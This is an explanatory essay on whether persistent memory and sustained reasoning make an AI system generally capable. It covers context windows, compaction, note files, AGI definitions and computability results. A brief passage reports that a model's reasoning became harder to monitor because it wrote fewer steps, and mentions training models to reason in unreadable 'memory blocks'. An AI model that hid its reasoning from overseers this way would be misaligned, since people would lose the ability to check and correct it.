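# Whether Persistent Memory and Sustained Reasoning Show That an AI System Is Generally Capable

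## How an AI system remembers and reasons

An AI system has persistent memory if it can keep information from one task and use it in a later one. It sustains its reasoning if it can work on one problem through many dependent steps, for minutes or for weeks, and still use its earlier conclusions. Many people expect a system with both abilities to be as capable as a person, or to be dangerous, and the question is whether either follows from having them.

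Answering the question takes some knowledge of how AI systems work, because "memory" in these systems covers several stores that hold different information and lose it in different ways.

### The model and its harness

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token at a time. (A token is a word or a piece of one; English averages about four tokens for every three words.) How the model continues the text depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers adjusted during training and then froze. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that praising a good answer in a chat doesn't change the weights, so the next question goes to the same model.

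What users experience as the system remembering them comes mostly from the harness, the software around the model. The harness selects the text the model receives, gives it tools such as a command line, and stores what carries over from one step to the next. In a coding agent, the harness sends the task to the model, runs the command in the model's output, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model for the next command.

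Suppose a company asks such an agent to fix a fault in its billing program, which sometimes charges a customer twice. On the first day the agent checks the database as a possible cause and rules it out, then tries a longer timeout (the time the program waits for the bank to reply), which does not help. On the second day it finds that when the bank replies slowly, the program sends the charge again, although the first one went through. On the third day it writes a fix and tests it. A month later the company notices that some refunds are going out twice.

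At any moment the model can take into account only what is in its context window, which holds the instructions, the messages, the files it has opened, the results of its commands and its own output so far. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, likens the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Anthropic's newer Claude models have windows of a million tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares such figures with the lengths of well-known books. *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens, would fit in a window of that size.

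However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text in a model's context window grows, an effect known as "context rot". This weakness is shrinking fast for plain recall. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3% on a test of finding planted items in texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reasoning as text that later steps can read

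A model produces each token by passing the text once through a fixed stack of layers. If a problem needs more successive operations than the stack can perform, the model cannot solve it in a single pass, but it can write intermediate results into its context window for later passes to use. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and they call models trained to produce a lot of it "reasoning models". In the billing repair, the model might write that the two charges have different request numbers, so the database did not simply copy a record, and it could then use that conclusion in later steps without working it out again.

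*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what any transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) can do without the content of its chain of written steps. In the paper's experiment on two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Those models were small, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and a larger model may do more in a single pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure of this single-pass capacity, "opaque serial depth", in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without intermediate steps that a person could interpret, so any longer computation has to go through the chain.

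This is true of the present design, but other designs are possible. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains models to do their intermediate work in "memory blocks", fixed sequences of special tokens that don't spell out any reasoning. Models that use ordinary reasoning chains can also write less. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and says one reason is that Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps.

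### What survives three days of work

Companies usually hide the chain of thought from their users. According to OpenAI's developer guide, it can be a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, but the developer receives only an opaque item in place of the text. Anthropic supplies an encrypted copy, which the harness must return unchanged with the next call. In retained reasoning, the harness does this and the service puts the old reasoning back into the window, so later steps can build on it.

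For a long time, developers usually discarded a model's reasoning. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models by default dropped their reasoning at the end of each turn (one user message and everything the model does in response). The billing agent's history would still show that it lengthened the timeout and that the tests failed, but not why it expected the timeout to matter, so the agent would have to work that out again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness for puzzle games that discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time.

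OpenAI's models can reuse retained reasoning only within one model family, so if the company upgrades its agent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on the second day, the new model can't use the first day's reasoning. Anthropic bills retained reasoning as output when the model produces it, and again as input in each later call that includes it.

The visible history of messages, commands and results is the most faithful store, since it keeps details such as the exact wording of an early error message, but it is also the largest. The model can use the history only by processing it as input, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens again with each new response. Generating new text also costs more when the history is long. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models and found that a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much to produce with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Customers rarely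 notice this difference because the advertised price per token is usually the same at any length.

Eventually the context window fills. Anthropic's service rejects a request that exceeds the window. Some harnesses delete the oldest messages first, which in the billing repair would remove the evidence that the database was not at fault.

Compaction is the less drastic remedy. A model summarises the history, and work continues from the summary. In OpenAI's version, the developer sets a threshold, say 200,000 tokens. When the text exceeds it, the server replaces earlier material with a shorter item that carries forward the state of the work and the reasoning. OpenAI encrypts this item and does not intend people to read it, so a developer cannot check what it left out by reading it.

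Summarising an agent's history partway through a task can make the agent more likely to fail. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway and had one of twelve models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had needed. Its success rate fell to 56.7% on average, and to 68.5% with the best summariser. When a summary left something out, the agent often repeated old work until it ran out of actions. When a summary presented a tentative finding as a conclusion, the agent was more likely to stop early. In the billing repair, a summary could change "the timeout may be involved" to "the timeout is the cause", and the company could end up with a fix that doesn't work.

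Belcak and colleagues found that frequent compaction reduced strong models' accuracy little or not at all across a broad range of long tasks, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' result. The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues used a harsher test, which kept only a tenth of the text and left the agent no spare actions for looking things up again.

The other part is where the progress was stored. Belcak and colleagues' agents worked at a command line, where they could still open files after the conversation had been shortened.

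Chen and colleagues cut off some coding runs three quarters of the way through and gave the agent neither history nor summary. The agent still finished 71.9% of the tasks when it had the partly edited code, compared with 15.6% when it had to start from the original code with the same few actions left. The partly edited code preserved a record of the earlier work, but evidence found in a web search is not preserved this way. In web search tasks, success after compaction fell from 52.9% for early cuts to 34.6% for late ones.

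Three days of work may need several compactions, and *CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that summarising a summary loses more information each time. To avoid this, it proposes discarding the old summary and compacting only the latest stretch of work.

Keeping notes avoids repeated compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed, and the billing agent needs that information on the second day to avoid lengthening the timeout again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes missed. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model makes calls to create, read or edit ordinary files that the developer's own software stores. The service adds a standing instruction to assume that the window may reset at any moment and that any unrecorded progress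 will be lost. For projects that run over several sessions, Anthropic recommends a progress log that the model reads at the start of each new session.

Files last until someone deletes them and cost almost nothing to store, but every line the harness loads takes up room in the context window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes when a session starts, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. People can add a file of instructions, but the model follows long files less reliably, and if two rules conflict, it may follow either one.

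When the store is larger, the harness can search it instead of loading everything. In retrieval-augmented generation, the harness looks up passages that seem relevant to the current question and puts only those into the context window. Anthropic uses this method to search a user's past chats. Memory can therefore fail because nobody wrote the note, because the note is out of date, or because the search didn't find it.

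The remaining option is to change the model's weights. Developers can retrain the model on new material or use low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Google's experimental Titans design attaches a small memory module whose weights change during use. Information stored in weights takes up no room in the context window and is available in every later call. But training takes much more work than writing a note, and it can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

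### The second fault, a month later

When the double refunds appear, the agent starts a new session with an empty context window. It probably can't access its reasoning from the first repair. OpenAI, for example, keeps a stored response for 30 days unless the developer has attached it to a persistent conversation, and a new session wouldn't load it either way. The compacted summary also belongs to the old conversation.

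The corrected billing code is still there, and an agent that opens the right file can copy the approach. The agent can also find the failed timeout experiment in a searchable history, if it looks for it. A good note is more useful. If it records that the double charges came from a repeated request after a slow reply, and that a longer timeout made no difference, the agent can test that explanation within minutes. The model's weights are the same as they were on the first morning, unless someone has trained the model since then.

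### Three things "memory" can mean

People use the word "memory" for holding a phone number in mind while dialling it, recalling last Tuesday's meeting, and knowing how to ride a bicycle. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, draws similar distinctions when it compares AI systems to the brain. It compares an agent's running workspace to the prefrontal cortex, which keeps items in use; external stores to the hippocampus, which quickly records particular events; and the weights to the neocortex, which slowly builds up knowledge and skill. The match is loose, because the hippocampal category includes reference texts that a model can search, such as encyclopedia entries, which don't record anything the system did.

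Still, the distinction prevents the common mistake of treating a stored record as greater skill. The agent with a good note repairs the refunds faster because it has a record of an event. It need not have become a better programmer, and it may do no better than before on a fault that no note covers. The distinction is less clear when a note holds a general rule, such as "when something happens twice, look for a repeated request". With that file loaded, the agent behaves as though it had acquired a skill, but it loses that skill if the file is deleted.

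Memory can also be classified by how long it lasts. Within-task memory is what the system keeps while it works on one task. For the billing agent, this is mainly the history, the retained reasoning and the summaries. Cross-task memory lasts beyond the task, in notes, searchable records or changed weights. Only cross-task memory is persistent memory in the full sense, and a system can be very good at three-day repairs without it.

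### Long work and thinking that never stops

During a three-day repair, an agent makes a long series of separate calls to the model. Anthropic, for example, caps the output of each call to its newer models at 128,000 tokens. The model computes nothing while a test runs or while the agent waits for someone to answer a question. The next call starts from whatever the harness supplies.

Interruptions do surprisingly little harm to an AI system's reasoning. When Belcak and colleagues allowed models at most one action per context on long software tasks, performance did not collapse. Sustained reasoning can stop and start any number of times, as long as earlier conclusions are available when later steps depend on them.

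In a system that never stopped thinking, the harness would keep calling the model even with no task outstanding, and the model would keep revising old conclusions and raising new questions. A simple loop could do this for anyone paying for the tokens, though it does not guarantee useful thoughts. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a product with a more limited feature called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns and tidies the notes accordingly. At the billing company, such a review might connect the double charges with the double refunds and write down the rule about repeated requests before a third case occurred.

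## What general capability means and how it might be inferred

General capability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that no test is generally accepted.

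Definitions of general capability differ over how many kinds of task a system must handle and, separately, how well it must handle them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow machine. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. Definitions also differ in how much memory and reasoning they require. If a definition requires both, finding them in a system partly amounts to checking that the system meets the definition.

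### A well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists built by giving people many tests and working out which results rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each ten points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

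They scored two models. The last column of the table below shows what GPT-5's total would have been with full marks for every kind of memory and reasoning.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5 with full memory and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
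| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **82** |

Memory and reasoning make up 40% of general capability under this definition. GPT-5 scored 15 of those 40 points. If it had scored all 40, it would still have been 18 points short of 100, and nearly all of the missing points were for seeing, hearing and speed.

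Even 82% overstates how much persistent memory would help, because much of what these tests classify as memory has little to do with carrying information from one task to the next. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, and the six points it lost were for sounds, images and combinations of the two. Four of the six points it lost on retrieval were for making up facts. Persistent memory wouldn't have improved its processing of sound, and would have done little to reduce its fabrications. Only long-term storage corresponds closely to cross-task memory, and full marks there alone would have brought GPT-5 to 67%.

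GPT-5 scored zero on all of the storage tests, which are easy for people. They include recalling the name of someone met yesterday, summarising the conflict in a film from last weekend, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

Whether a 2026 agent would also score zero depends on whether its notes count as long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength in one ability to cover a weakness in another. Their main example is filling a long context window to make up for missing storage, which they consider an inefficient workaround that fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

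In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this has the odd consequence of making a model's attributed intelligence depend on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Still, their rule seems better for judging what a system can do, because an agent that repairs the refunds by reading its notes has completed the task, whether or not a psychologist would call the notes memory.

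The 57% score is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it is weak evidence of how far the systems of late 2026 have to go. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra came out, Todd expected GPT-5.4 in an agent harness to beat GPT-5's result, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Nobody seems to have published an official update. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still took its scores for a frontier model from those figures.

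### The trouble with adding up

Adding points assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, since a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be badly handicapped by that lack. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total instead, one that punishes imbalance. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

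AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores on the separate abilities. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. A system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%. The lower the exponent, the more the weak ability lowers the result. Fourati's final measure is the average of the results as *p* runs from −1 to 1.

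On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati works from a total for GPT-5 one point above the table's.)

Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for long-term storage. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with one hundredth instead would give about 39%. No test could tell these two tiny amounts of memory apart, so the exact figure of 24% deserves little weight.

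Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a storage score of 30%. The ordinary average rises from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. The larger rise follows from the formula, in which a near-zero score on any ability sharply lowers the result. A model with no sense of rhythm would score just as low if rhythm were one of the ten abilities, so the simulation isn't strong evidence that memory is what holds these models back.

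Evidence that other abilities depend on the weak one would justify the formula. Fourati points to research on people, in whom limits on working memory and processing speed hold back reasoning and learning. Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This comparison is weak evidence because percentages on two different tests don't share a scale.

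Even with full marks for all four kinds of memory and reasoning, GPT-5 would fall short of 100% on either average, scoring about 76% on Fourati's measure and 82% on the simple total.

### Learning any skill, or doing most paid work

ARC Prize is a foundation that builds tests on which people do well and AI systems have done badly. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition doesn't mention memory or reasoning, although a system could hardly acquire a skill without keeping what it had learned.

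In the foundation's current test, ARC-AGI-3, the player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions, explores it, builds a model of how it works, guesses the goal and plans how to reach it. The player needs reasoning to work out the rules and within-task memory to apply them twenty moves later. The test doesn't measure whether the player would still know the game a month later. People usually keep the skills they acquire, so ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of what the definition seems to require.

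ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. In a harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

The count also leaves out everything the model took in before the game began. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet first. Current models learn skills far less efficiently than people if training is counted, though Astra has already overtaken the people tested on ARC Prize's narrower count.

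OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Such a system must be able to do many kinds of work well without someone directing each step.

Memory and reasoning matter here only as means of getting work done. Translating short letters takes little of either, while running a building project for six months takes a great deal of both. How much of "most economically valuable work" resembles the building project depends on the economy, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that most jobs require learning on the job. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. Todd takes the definition to mean that employers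 would rather hire the AI for almost any job, and judged that earlier models clearly didn't meet it.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of their definition because the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, a system could match an educated adult on all ten abilities in their definition and still be too expensive to employ, or useless for manual work.

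### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that an AI with memory and reasoning "would basically be AGI" might mean any of these:

- **Sufficient:** any system with persistent memory and sustained reasoning is generally capable.
- **Necessary:** no system is generally capable without them.
- **Last missing part:** today's models have everything else, so adding these two abilities would make them generally capable.
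- **Evidence:** finding both abilities in a system should make one more confident that it is generally capable.

Persistent memory and sustained reasoning are not sufficient for general capability, as a simple counterexample shows. A chess program that stores every game it has played and can spend a week on one position, building on its earlier analysis, has both but can't write a shopping list. Defenders of the inference might reply that they meant reasoning about any subject. But that definition of reasoning already includes generality, so we learn nothing new by inferring general capability from it.

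Burnell and colleagues count memory, reasoning and learning among ten faculties that general intelligence needs. The other seven are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If they are right, a system needs memory and reasoning to match the full breadth of human ability, but those two are far from enough.

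However, whether memory is necessary for general capability depends heavily on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues make it necessary by definition, since a system can't score 100% on their scale without full marks for memory. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google doesn't require it, and told Musser that AGI arrived when machines started to have language. He and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were general because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Those models forgot everything between conversations unless someone supplied it again.

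Whether general capability requires memory also depends on the kind of memory. *Continual Learning*, an essay that calls continual learning the missing piece of AGI, gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A dated list on the robot's disk would solve this problem without changing its weights, so the example shows only that the robot needs a record. A robot that has to become a better gardener over the years is a stronger example of the need for continual learning.

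### The argument for a last missing part

The claim that memory and reasoning are the last missing part is the most interesting of the four, because it could be true even though the chess program refutes sufficiency. It concerns only systems that can already do a great deal. The argument has three premises:

1. Today's models have every other component of general capability.
2. They lack persistent memory and sustained reasoning.
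3. Adding these abilities will meet no new obstacle, and the combined system will work.

If all three are true, adding the two abilities to an AI system would make it generally capable. Few people defend the argument in exactly this form, but several come close.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) make the case most carefully in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Khoja also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. They go through the abilities on which GPT-5 loses points and judge how hard each gap will be to close. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people average 88.9%, so Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close this gap. They expect the same for hearing, speed, working memory and made-up facts. The exception is continual learning, which they think needs a breakthrough, but only one about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

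This makes memory the last hard part, though not the only missing one. Khoja and Hiscott's list of unfinished work also includes visual reasoning and an intuitive grasp of physics, and the best models of 2025 did barely better than chance on a test of intuitive physics. Their argument depends on progress on these continuing while someone solves memory. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote in a note to their essay that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

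Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that models already have great abilities but crude limitations keep them from using them. He wrote that developers can "unhobble" a model by giving it tools, time to think before it answers, and enough context to learn how a company works, as a new employee would. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker". His forecast also relied on far larger training runs.

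Todd rejects the idea that AI already has the raw intelligence for AGI and only needs the right software around it. Todd thinks some of the gaps look like gaps in basic skill. Even if software would close them, Todd argues, building that software is a large part of the work, so nobody has AGI until someone has built it.

*Real AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines the goal as a reasoning, reflective entity with autonomy and learning. It argues that adding each of these to a language model is easy compared with building the model, and that each makes the others work better. For instance, a system that remembers the results of slow reasoning can then reason faster. One commenter warned that getting many parts to work together is what engineers call "integration hell", but expected them to get through it. Another objected that this made the job sound too easy, because the connections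 between the parts would have to be learned rather than programmed in.

Other prominent researchers say that models lack memory and reasoning, but do not claim that these are all they lack. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an interview in which Hassabis listed "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory" among the things models lacked. (Hierarchical planning means breaking a large goal into smaller goals, and those into steps.) He added that the models were inconsistent, very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, listed four requirements in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In his view, language models had these only in primitive form, if at all. His list therefore supports the claim that memory and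 reasoning are necessary, but counts against the claim that nothing else is missing.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a longer list of six problems: continual learning, hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. That claim is hard to reconcile with Astra, which learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. The list still matters, though, because a system can remember everything and remain unreliable.

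The premise that models have every component of general capability besides memory and reasoning was false for GPT-5, which fell 18 points short on the other components. The premise is probably closer to the truth at the end of 2026, but nobody can say how close without newer scores.

The premise that the two abilities are absent has held up less well. Reasoning models have existed since 2024, and the agents described earlier keep notes between sessions and work for days. If notes and retained reasoning are the abilities in question, then the last part is already in place, and today's agents should be generally capable. Anyone who denies that they are must either give up the argument or say that it was always about something more demanding, such as improving with experience as a new employee does. Most defenders would choose the more demanding version, and I think they would be right to, but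 "memory" in that sense is much harder to add than a folder of files.

The premise that adding memory meets no new obstacle is also doubtful, because memory introduces new kinds of failure. A system with memory can act on an outdated note, which a system without memory cannot do. In Chen and colleagues' compaction experiments, overconfident summaries made agents more likely to stop too early. Engineers may well fix such faults once they find them.

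### How much a memory test can reveal

Memory and reasoning might be evidence that a system is general even if they don't make it general. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems that are not general also have them.

Some invented numbers make this clear. Suppose that before any test, one thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is generally capable. Suppose also that 95% of general systems pass a certain memory test, and that 60% of non-general systems pass it too. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are general and 190 of those pass. The other 800 are not general, and 480 of those pass. So 670 systems pass, of which 190 are general:

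190 / (190 + 480) ≈ 28%

Passing the test raises the estimated chance that a system is general only from 20% to 28%, but failing lowers it much more, to about 3%, because just 10 of the 330 systems that fail are general.

The two results differ so much because, in this example, almost all general systems have memory, but so do many other systems. Lacking memory is therefore much stronger evidence against general capability than having it is in favor. If only 5% of non-general systems passed, a pass would raise the estimate to about 83%. If 90% passed, because every cheap chatbot came with a notes file, a pass would raise it to only about 21%. Passing therefore becomes weaker evidence of general capability as memory products spread.

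Adding a test of sustained reasoning helps only if it rules out systems that the memory test did not. If the two tests have the same pass rates and their results are independent within each group, passing both would raise the estimate from 28% to about 39%. If the same harness feature lets a system pass both tests, the estimate stays at 28%.

The 95% figure also depends on how general capability is defined. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks general systems without lasting memory existed in 2023, would put it far lower, and failure would then be much weaker evidence against general capability.

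These rates also can't be taken from research on people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a good memory is some evidence of a person's other abilities. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for long-term storage, which would be astonishing in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a test adapted from one for people may not measure the same property in a machine, and that differences in memory, tools and prompts can make scores hard to compare.

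Developers can also build the ability that a test measures. If a system fails the memory test and then passes because its developer added a notes file, the estimate should not rise from 3% to 28%, because the pass rates describe systems as they were found, before anyone added the missing ability. The estimate should rise only to the extent that poor memory was limiting the system on other tasks. Finding that out requires running the same model on those tasks with and without the memory.

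## What memory adds in the theory of computation

The chess program showed that a system can have memory and reasoning and still be narrow. Computability theory, which studies what machines can compute at all, offers a better argument that the two are sufficient for general capability. A small, fixed set of rules can carry out any computation if it has unlimited memory to read and change. If thinking is a form of computation, then a language model with enough memory could apparently think anything a person can.

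### From five cups to any computation

Suppose someone lines up five cups, labelled A to E, and swaps two of them at a time. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 2 gives E, C, A, D, B. The order of the swaps matters, because the same three swaps in reverse give C, E, B, D, A.

A finite automaton can keep track of the cups. It has a fixed number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the latest input. Five cups can be arranged in 120 orders, so an automaton with 120 states can track them through a million swaps. But no finite automaton can check, for rows of any length, whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. It would have to count without limit, and because its number of states is fixed, two different counts would eventually lead to the same state.

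A Turing machine removes this limit by adding an endless tape divided into cells. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one cell, and its rules determine what to write there, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can perform any computation that any mechanism can.

Alan Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. Such universal machines can be very small: one, U₁₅,₂, has 15 states and two symbols.

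### A language model in place of the rules

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) applied this idea to an existing language model. If a model reads at most a fixed number of tokens and always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs is finite, though it has more than 19,000 digits.

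Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, an external memory that stores values under names. A loop takes a prompt from the memory, inserts the symbol from the current tape position and sends the result to the model. The loop then stores the model's output, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which prompt to use next. Schuurmans restricted the loop to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so that the surrounding software could not be the source of the universality.

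Each of the 15 states of U₁₅,₂ has its own prompt. Only 29 different inputs can ever reach the model, and Schuurmans found that its output was correct for all of them. The model and its memory can therefore in principle run any program, without any change to the model's weights.

The proof requires little of the model, though, since a table with 29 lines could replace all 540 billion weights. Schuurmans also couldn't get Flan-U-PaLM to follow "if-then-else" instructions reliably, and had to write every rule with "if-then" alone. A system can therefore be universal and still fail at something beginning programmers learn early.

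*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that a language model can be computationally universal without external memory if it can keep generating text indefinitely. Its output then serves as the memory, organised as a queue.

Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, gives the most general form of the argument, claiming that two abilities are enough for universal computation. The first is to read the current state, work out the next one and keep it. The second is to look up any earlier state without error and know the order in which the states occurred.

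The proof replaces the tape with a log. Whenever the simulated machine writes a symbol, the system records the symbol, the cell and the time. To find out what a cell contains, it looks up the latest entry for that cell. If the only entries for cell 7 are a 1 at step 12 and a 0 at step 40, then the cell contains a 0 at step 50. According to Garrison's analysis, this slows the computation by at most a logarithmic factor.

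An agent with a searchable history has something like both abilities. Garrison concludes that recent advances in AI come from better memory rather than more sophisticated components, citing the ARC puzzles, on which advanced models scored 5% to 14% with direct prompting and 55.5% with test-time training. But test-time training adjusts a model's weights using examples from the puzzle being solved, so the improvement is at least as much evidence for learning as for keeping records.

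In the proof, the system works out the next step of a universal machine, so the theorem also requires a third ingredient, the rules for computing that step. A thermostat that logs every temperature it has measured has a state and a perfect history, but it can't run a spreadsheet. This is a small correction, since the missing rules would fit on a page, but it means that memory alone isn't sufficient even for universality. An agent working from a summary of its history also fails to meet the theorem's strict requirement of error-free access.

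### What written steps add to a transformer

A transformer answering in a single pass lacks both an endless tape and successive steps. Such a transformer probably can't track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps, even though remembering which of the 120 possible orders the cups are in takes only seven bits.

The reason comes from circuit theory. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates, where each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote and can have any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. These proofs assume a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

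Tracking five cups is a form of the word problem for the group S₅. This problem is complete for NC¹, which means that any other problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no fixed transformer can track five cups through shuffles of every length in one pass. This limit doesn't apply to four cups, because shallow circuits can solve that case.

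Many tasks have the same structure as the five-cup problem. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) finds this structure in following chess moves and evaluating computer code, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) finds it in following objects through a video.

Writing out the steps removes the difficulty, because the model writes the new order of the cups after each swap and the next pass has to apply only one more. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains as the number of written steps grows with the input length *n*. The last row of the table comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

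| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which need memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a finite automaton can solve, including the cups, but nothing that needs more than memory proportional to *n* |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly P, the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time |
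| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

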